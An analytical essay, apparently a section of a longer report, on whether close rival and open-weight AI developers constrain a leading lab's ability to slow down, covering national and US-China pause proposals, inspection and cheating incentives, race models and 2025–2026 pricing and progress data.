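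Plan C fits the measured lead over China fairly well, since a leader that halted would have roughly four to ten months before Chinese labs caught up. It fits the lead over other American companies badly, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too close together for any of them to delay by two months unless the other two also slow down.

Plan B needs the government to solve that problem first. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes one way to do this. The US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to move computing power from the trailing American companies to the leading one. The leader then has no close domestic rival and far more compute than China, so it has time to rebuild its systems more safely. The scenario depends on China being short of chips and on the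 government trusting one company with most of the country's AI.

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 would bind all the American companies equally instead. The government could:

- order a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
- require them to spend at least 70% of it on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable;
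- let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate their research;
- set a maximum level of risk per month, as judged by outside assessors who work inside the companies.

The group thinks rules like these could buy at most about a year if China didn't adopt its own, and recommends speeding up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That fallback depends on the government recognizing the threat in time. The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional version. The government would first define which kinds of automated research are dangerous, then push companies to move compute and staff to new applications or safety work only once they crossed that threshold.

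### Slowing down at the wrong time

Some of these rules could make things worse. Gan simulates them with a follower that races throughout and compares the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| Policy in the leading country | Leader's own risk, ignoring the follower | Risk from both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 65% | 97% |
| Research only with older models | 68% | 87% |
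| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety throughout | Not compared | 41% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | Not compared | 29% |

The ceiling on risk and the restriction to older models reduce the danger from the leader's own systems, but they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when its models are most capable. The follower, which does less safety research, then draws close while both countries have very dangerous systems. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Fixed limits on compute spread the delay over the whole period and avoid most of this problem.

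The AI Futures Project wants the opposite timing. It considers a slowdown most valuable late in the takeoff, when the risks are greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research, so it prefers the risk ceiling to fixed shares of compute. It concedes that more time at lower capability levels might be better if companies can't stop theft and distillation. The disagreement is therefore partly about followers, because the case for waiting is strong for a leader with no close competitor and gets weaker the more easily others can catch up.

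Gan's percentages deserve little trust because he built them on the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example. He also assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can then defend the rest of the world. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, a 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%, compared with 99% at full speed. In that case, a leader achieves little by slowing down alone, and the follower's own safety practices matter much more.

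### Why closer rivals shorten an agreement

If a leader can gain only a few months by slowing down alone, the obvious alternative is for both sides to stop. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China do this. In its announcement, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and says the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

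The two countries don't need to trust each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, they would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and then move nearly all of those into data centres that the other side's inspectors could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this could cover 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly put the share of AI compute in large data centres that countries could declare at about 99%.

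Gan asks how long such a pause can last. Both countries stop improving their models, but he assumes they keep adding computing power. The later a country secretly restarted its research, the more chips it would have and the faster it would catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, even though the visible gap in ability would stay the same during the pause.

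A shorter catch-up time means inspectors have to work faster, and at some point that costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan illustrates this with invented payoffs for each country:

1. Cooperating is worth 2.5, racing is worth 1.0, and cheating without being stopped is worth 3.2.
2. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side goes back to racing. At these payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a cheat before it draws level is enough to make cheating pointless.
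3. At the start, the inspections needed for a 32% chance cost each country 0.86. That leaves 1.64, which is better than racing.
4. After two years, with half as long to catch a cheat, the same 32% costs 1.80. That leaves 0.70, which is worse than racing, so the countries would refuse to pay.

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never begins. Gan also finds that the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, because this makes cooperating safer and more valuable.

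The agreement ends sooner if the follower does more of its own research. In the next table, the follower is always six months behind, and only the source of its progress changes.

| Share of the follower's progress from copying | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month that cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
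| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

Deterring the last follower, which has as much compute as the leader, takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first follower. An agreement becomes possible, though, if inspections cost half as much. If two countries are equal in both ability and compute, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead isn't worth much. Cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a lead of a year's full-speed progress, but it is never worthwhile if six months' progress is enough.

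Close followers may not make everyone more willing to cooperate. Parity may well make the follower willing to negotiate, and Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. But parity also gives each side less time to respond if the other cheats.

Gan's dates all fall short of the five-year pause in Plan A. But they probably understate how long Plan A could last, because his timeline depends on the growth of compute. Plan A puts new chips under inspection, so a cheat could use only the chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop of AI improving AI. One commenter on the announcement would go further and restrict the supply of chips instead of building more data centres, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years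 in many cases.

Even inspected chips become a problem if the agreement breaks down, because both countries could turn all of them to research at once. The AI Futures Project worries about this "dry tinder" and proposes that the countries be able to destroy each other's compute. Alexander points out that arms-control treaties do end. START and its successor lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

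### What open weights leave outside an agreement

An agreement of this kind relies on monitoring the large data centres where companies train new models. Open-weight models already in circulation run on much smaller machines, where inspectors wouldn't find them. A pause would therefore stop the best closed models from improving, while everyone outside it could keep fine-tuning the best open-weight model released before it began.

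The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on what the open models already released can do when it starts. An open model that can write malware is a serious problem for defenders, but it doesn't help anyone restart a takeoff. An open model that could do most of an AI researcher's job would let any group with a few servers automate much of its AI research. Countries outside the agreement could then continue while its members paused, though slowly for lack of chips. Today's open models are some way from that, even though GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of post-training. Governments that want to pause at a given capability level would have to stop open releases before models reach it, which means agreeing on a limit months or years before the pause.

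A country could also evade inspectors if training came to need less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, a training run that once took all of a country's chips would fit on the hidden 1.5% after about 22 months. At a threefold annual fall, it would take nearly four years. Those rates come from a field where researchers publish and experiment freely, and Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, so the actual time would probably be longer. Alexander worries that chips and algorithms could eventually improve so much that university-grade equipment could train a dangerous AI, and then no agreement could rely on inspections.

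Plan A's Total Research Transparency would require leading companies to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Alexander says the models would run in monitored data centres and be available to the whole world. An open-weight release today does nearly the reverse, providing the model but usually not the method for building it. Under Plan A, running a model would leave a record, even though everybody, including cheats, would know how to build it.

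Commenters on the AI Futures Project announcement disagreed about publishing algorithms. One argued that almost every advance in AI had come from people giving away ideas, so forbidding this would be the best way to slow the field. He feared that somebody would otherwise publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. A third asked what would keep the deal stable if only the two governments knew such a method, since each could use it without the other finding out.

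In Gan's terms, publishing algorithms raises the rate of copying, so a side that cheats would catch up faster. It also helps each side see what the other is doing. Which effect is larger depends on how well inspections work. If inspectors can see 98.5% of the chips, publishing seems the better choice, because a hidden project would know the method but lack the compute to use it. That advantage disappears as training requires less compute.

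### What limited the leaders in 2026

AI companies have started to say publicly that they want to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Hosting evaluators takes some effort and reduces a company's secrecy, but it slows the company very little. The other two steps would slow a company down, but they depend on its competitors.

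The clearest test so far is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Even a follower that did all its own research would need roughly as long to catch up as it was behind. Moonshot was about three months behind, so it couldn't have overtaken Anthropic during the delay, but OpenAI and Google could have.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states makes sense for a long pause, because Chinese laboratories could plausibly catch up in four to ten months. For a pause of a few weeks, his American competitors are a greater constraint. One delay can't prove what motivated the company. Followers can also put pressure on a leader without overtaking it, for example by taking its customers with cheaper models.

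The limit set by American rivals is also easier to remove than the one set by Chinese rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could, with almost no preparation, order all the American companies to slow down. No company would then lose its place to a domestic rival, and the country could use whatever lead it has over China to slow down. The letter that employees of the leading companies signed in July asked the government to support an international effort, which would also deal with the Chinese limit.

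## Whether followers speed up the whole field

A close follower can make a leader hurry as well as making it harder for the leader to stop. But a follower can also slow the field, by taking the customers whose money pays for research. Three effects raise the pace:

- A leader with a rival close behind brings releases and spending forward, because waiting could cost it customers.
- Followers publish ideas of their own, and leaders can use them.
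- Open models give more people something to build on, so more people look for improvements.

Two effects lower it:

- Copying shortens the time in which a discovery earns extra money, so a leader has less reason to invest in the next one.
- Cheap models take revenue, so a leader has less money to invest.

### Openness in the short run and the long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed most of these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before capable open-weight language models existed. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. An open-weight release usually shares less than that.

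In the short run, he expected openness to spread existing techniques faster, since more people can use an idea at almost no extra cost. He thought this effect would be small because researchers already published so much.

Over a longer period, what matters is whether companies keep doing research. Bostrom drew on an economic tradition that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. A temporary monopoly makes products more expensive today, but it also gives companies a reason to invent. If everyone can use a discovery at once, that reason gets weaker. It doesn't disappear, though, for several reasons:

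- Copying takes time, so the inventor still has the idea to itself for a while.
- A company that does original research is better at understanding everybody else's.
- The inventor may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads, as Alibaba does with its cloud business.
- Good researchers like to publish, so an open company finds it easier to hire them.

Bostrom guessed that a company's choice to be open speeds up progress, especially in theory and in production methods, while a rule that makes everyone open could speed it up or slow it down. He was less sure about giving away a finished product that competes directly with commercial ones, because this might drive out more private research than it adds. Open-weight models are more like such a product than like a published theorem.

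He thought the closeness of the race mattered more in the long run than its speed, since he expected a bit more openness to have only a modest effect on when advanced AI arrives. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. A leader that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system might then have to give up its lead. It might also have to reject a safe design that runs more slowly.

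Faster progress could hurt safety even without a close race. Bostrom argued that safety researchers already publish most of their work, and that extra openness would therefore speed them up less than everyone else.

He also saw that early openness might do little harm. Ideas that a lab publishes many years before advanced AI would probably have spread by then anyway, so the lab could start open and close later. But a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share anything. Alibaba's reversal over its top model line shows how quickly a policy can change.

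### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of how rivalry could speed up a leader. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
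3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can afford:

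leader's safety = Δ ÷ e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

In one example, enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the leader's capability is 1.5.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.3 |

In the middle row, the runner-up could win by dropping its safety to 0.3, but winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety of 0.5. Winning would then be worth 0.5 and losing only 0.4, so the runner-up would overtake the leader.

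The model doesn't represent time, but the score works roughly like speed. The leader is equally capable in all three rows, yet it goes faster as the runner-up gets closer. This happens even if the runner-up neither wins nor cuts its own precautions.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster because it shrinks the typical lead. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with enmity still at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.17 to 0.08 and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Those chances would be lower, at 50% and 80%, if no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues found that this ignorance was always the safest case. Public benchmarks and downloadable weights make real AI companies much better informed than the teams in that case.

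Several things are missing from the model, and some of them matter a great deal for followers:

- Capabilities are fixed before the race starts, so nobody can copy. A leader can't protect its advantage by hiding its work, and a follower can't gain by downloading a model.
- The race happens once and the winner takes everything. Real companies sell one model after another, and an unreliable one can lose them customers.
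- There is no government or agreement between teams, although the model's creators suggest both cooperation and mergers as remedies.
- Every unit of safety costs one unit of speed.

The last assumption is probably too harsh for some kinds of safety work. In Gan's scenario, moving the leader's whole safety budget to capability research would speed it up by only about 5%. Testing a model for three months before using it would delay the leader much more, so a hurried leader would be more tempted to cut the testing.

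The paper lists ways to make its model more realistic, such as adding uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and different levels of enmity between different teams. The model explains how a close follower could make a leader go faster and take more risks, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

### What leaders did after R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Few leading labs have said so clearly that a follower changed their timetable.

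Altman also took questions on Reddit that week. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that he expected OpenAI to keep producing better models but with a smaller lead than before. It also says that OpenAI's new o3-mini copied R1 by showing users its reasoning. VentureBeat reports that Altman said OpenAI was discussing whether to release model weights, but that some colleagues disagreed and it wasn't the top priority.

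OpenAI did publish open-weight models later that year, but R1 was only one reason. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead over competitors in general made a fully closed approach harder to justify.

Releasing models sooner gives the public a one-time gain but doesn't by itself make the field advance faster. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year and rivalry makes every company release its models two months sooner. The public then sees models that are 2.5 points better at any given date, but the frontier still rises by 15 points a year. Rivalry raises the pace permanently only if companies also train models sooner or spend more on research, and a hurried release doesn't show that they did.

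### What leaders did after K3

The reaction to Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 was mostly about prices.

| Date (2026) | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cut GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% |
| 13 August | Google | Launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of the previous version, until January 2027 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cut GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens, for three months |
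| August | Anthropic | Cancelled a 50% price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 that was due on 1 September |

A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports the August changes. OpenAI's July cuts came three days after Moonshot published K3's weights and only three weeks after OpenAI introduced the models, whereas price cuts often take months (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

The companies gave other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to give businesses predictable costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency and doesn't mention K3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, under human direction, rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains multiply, they save about 30%, far less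 than 80%. OpenAI describes other improvements without giving numbers, so efficiency may still explain the rest.

But a seller without competitors could keep the savings from lower costs as profit, so competition probably influenced how much of those savings reached customers. It is less clear which competitors mattered. The Huxiu commentary reports a common view that the price cuts responded both to cheap Chinese models and to rivalry among the American companies.

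K3 wasn't especially cheap. Artificial Analysis measured its cost at about $0.94 per task, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. That was close to the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol and about half that of Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot had set K3's output price at more than 3.5 times that of its previous model, and DeepSeek was also warning customers of large price increases. OpenAI made its deepest price cut to Luna, its cheapest model, which competes more directly with small, inexpensive Chinese models than with K3.

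Followers can also affect the pace through politics. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggested that strong open models like K3 could make the American government question whether to slow Anthropic and OpenAI with pre-release reviews, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Easing those reviews would speed up the leaders even if their own plans didn't change.

### More releases, smaller steps

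According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agentic era. This is consistent with rivalry making the leading companies hurry.

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. At a steady 15 ECI points a year, releases 120 days apart would each add about five points, and releases 51 days apart would each add about two. Companies may be dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The 51-day figure also describes OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete mainly with each other, so it is weak evidence about the effect of pressure from open-weight followers.

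In the Arena ratings, a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger next model, and Anthropic decided to delay its next model when Moonshot was closer than ever. Both are evidence against followers speeding up the field much.

### Ideas that flow back to the leaders

DeepSeek has given the leaders at least two useful methods, GRPO for reinforcement learning and an attention method that compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so it needs less memory to answer. Companies with closed models rarely publish how they train them, so outsiders can't tell how much these companies have gained from either method.

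How much a follower can speed up the leader depends on how much original research the follower does. In the earlier example of a halted leader, the imitator's own research was a fifth as fast as the leader's progress and the inventor's was four-fifths as fast. If half of each follower's discoveries were new and useful to the leader, the imitator would speed up the leader by 10% and the inventor would speed it up by 40%.

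Half is probably too high, because a leader with ten times the compute has probably already tried many of the same ideas. A follower that only copies would give the leader nothing. A follower that invents helps the leader most, but it would also overtake the leader soonest if the leader paused.

### Do people improve things faster when they can see the best solution?

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, offer some of the only numerical evidence on whether followers speed up the whole field. They studied when new records arrive in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. They argue that progress comes from a mix of people who start afresh with a new approach and people who improve one part of the best existing solution. Small improvements are much easier for people who can see that solution, so Yin and Wang predicted that openness would produce records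 faster.

They tested this on 19 Matlab programming contests with nearly 46,000 entries. The contestants wrote programs for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer, and a computer scored the results. In the earlier contests, contestants could see each other's entries throughout. In the later ones, entries were secret for the first two days and then visible to everyone. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many record-setting events as secret ones of the same length.

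Yin and Wang predict that open AI development should show the same pattern, but they don't test this. There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect:

- They counted records and didn't measure how large each one was. Ten records of one point each add ten points. Twenty-three records of half a point each add 11.5, which is 2.3 times as many records but only 15% more progress.
- A contest entry is the entire method, and an open-weight model isn't.
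- In the open contests the best entry was visible. In AI the best models are closed, so most improvements to an open model don't set a new record for the field.
- Contestants could try a small change almost for free, while testing a change to how a large model is trained can cost millions of dollars.
- Within the later contests, the open phase always came second, when contestants had already spent two days on the problem.

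Another of Yin and Wang's results may matter more for takeoff. In data-science competitions where entries stayed secret, the current record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of breaking one fell steeply as attempts accumulated. Their explanation is that only the record holder can make small improvements to the best solution. If the same is true of AI, a leader that keeps its best model private gains a growing advantage, and followers have to rely on rarer, larger breakthroughs.

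### What a company gets from opening its model

Open models can also speed up the company that releases them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate companies' incentives to open their models. In their economic model, a company chooses how open to make its AI model, and other developers then choose which one to build on. The company learns from their work and uses it to improve its next model, which attracts more developers.

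By one estimate, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies must expect most of the return later, through better future models. Volunteers improve open-source software such as Linux directly, whereas people who build on an open AI model help its owner indirectly, through their fine-tuning data, their applications and the ways they use it.

The conclusion depends on Jamison and Yu's assumption that owners pick the level of openness that suits them best. They work out how large the future benefits would have to be to justify that choice, and call the estimates preliminary. In this calculation, a company that opened its models for prestige or to please its government would look like one that expected great benefits from its users.

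They also cite research that points the other way. One theoretical paper found that rivals can benefit so much from a company's openness that investment falls. An empirical paper found that companies may have less reason to open their models as those models approach the frontier. If so, a shared base would help the field most while followers are far behind, and the base would shrink as they catch up.

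### The return on frontier research

An invented example shows how faster copying can weaken a leader's reason to invest. A research project costs $1 billion. It would earn a company an extra $150 million a month until followers copied the result, then $20 million a month until the product became obsolete a year after launch. The project would earn $1.15 billion and make a profit if followers took seven months, but it would earn only $760 million and lose money if they took four.

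This leaves out the customers a leader may lose to a rival if it cancels its project. Closer followers can therefore make research less profitable but also more necessary. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the market a small lead brings.

So far a small lead has been worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Open models also caught up fastest over the same period, and nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned without them.

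The threat to the leading labs is easiest to see in routine work. An AI investor told Axios that open models could eventually handle 95% of business queries and leave 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much. But if each query in the hard 5% cost 50 times as much as a routine one, the leading labs would still take in almost three-quarters of the money.

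Lower prices may not reduce revenue. After an 80% price cut, a company must sell five times as many tokens to earn the same amount, and after a 20% cut it must sell a quarter more. Big Technology reports that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects cheaper tokens to increase demand for running models for the foreseeable future. If he's right, leading labs could keep their income, but they would need more chips, or more efficient ones, to serve customers without taking chips from research.

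Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition and technical progress on the fall in AI prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should already be close to the cost of running it. Closed models can carry a profit margin that competition reduces, so the researchers attributed any faster fall in closed models' prices than in open models' prices to competition. Closed models' prices fell only slightly faster, and better methods explained much more of the overall decline. Open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, but the most accurate models were mostly closed. The data end before K3, so competition may have reduced margins more since then.

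Investors reacted to R1 more sharply than the leaders' finances seemed to justify. Share prices fell, then the "AI capex trade", Cloutier and colleagues' term for bets on AI infrastructure spending, quickly recovered. After K3, followers were also raising money. The Huxiu commentary reports that Alibaba issued new shares and Tencent sold part of its stake in the video company Kuaishou to pay for AI infrastructure, and that ByteDance might spend up to $70 billion in 2026. Funding does not seem to have collapsed after either release, though K3 is too recent for its effects to show up in new data centres or research programmes.

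By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were more exposed to a loss of investor confidence than OpenAI had been in January 2025. Axios reports that both were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. If investors stopped believing it would, the two companies could lose research funding much faster than they lost customers.

### Whether the frontier has sped up

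If followers speed up the field a lot, the best models should have improved faster as followers got closer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI did begin to rise faster in about April 2024, from which point it grew roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

R1 can't have caused this, because it came out nine months later. Open-weight models are also an unlikely cause, because none had yet matched GPT-4. Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have contributed, and so could larger training runs and better data.

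The score has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. It rose 17 points in the roughly 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year. The pace did not obviously change after R1 and K3, or as the lag for open models became much shorter.

That doesn't show that followers had no effect. If R1 had made everyone progress 10% faster from January 2025, or 1.5 extra points a year, the frontier would be about 2.5 points higher by September 2026 than otherwise. That difference is well within the uncertainty in a single model's score, and Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly pace vary by about as much as the effect.

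A steady trend could also hide larger effects that cancel out. Rivalry could have raised the pace while lower returns reduced it. Or followers may have offset a slowdown, as easy ideas ran out, by pushing the leaders to spend more. Changes in investment also take a long time to affect the trend, because companies need years to build data centres. Still, the trend makes it unlikely that followers have doubled the pace, since something else would have had to halve it at the same time.

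A better test would compare different skills over the same period, such as coding, where open models are close behind, and cyberattacks, where they aren't. If pressure from followers made leaders move faster, the leaders should have improved more in coding than their own effort and the ease of the subject would predict. The effect of that pressure is hard to isolate, because code is plentiful, easy to check and profitable, which would attract both leaders and followers.
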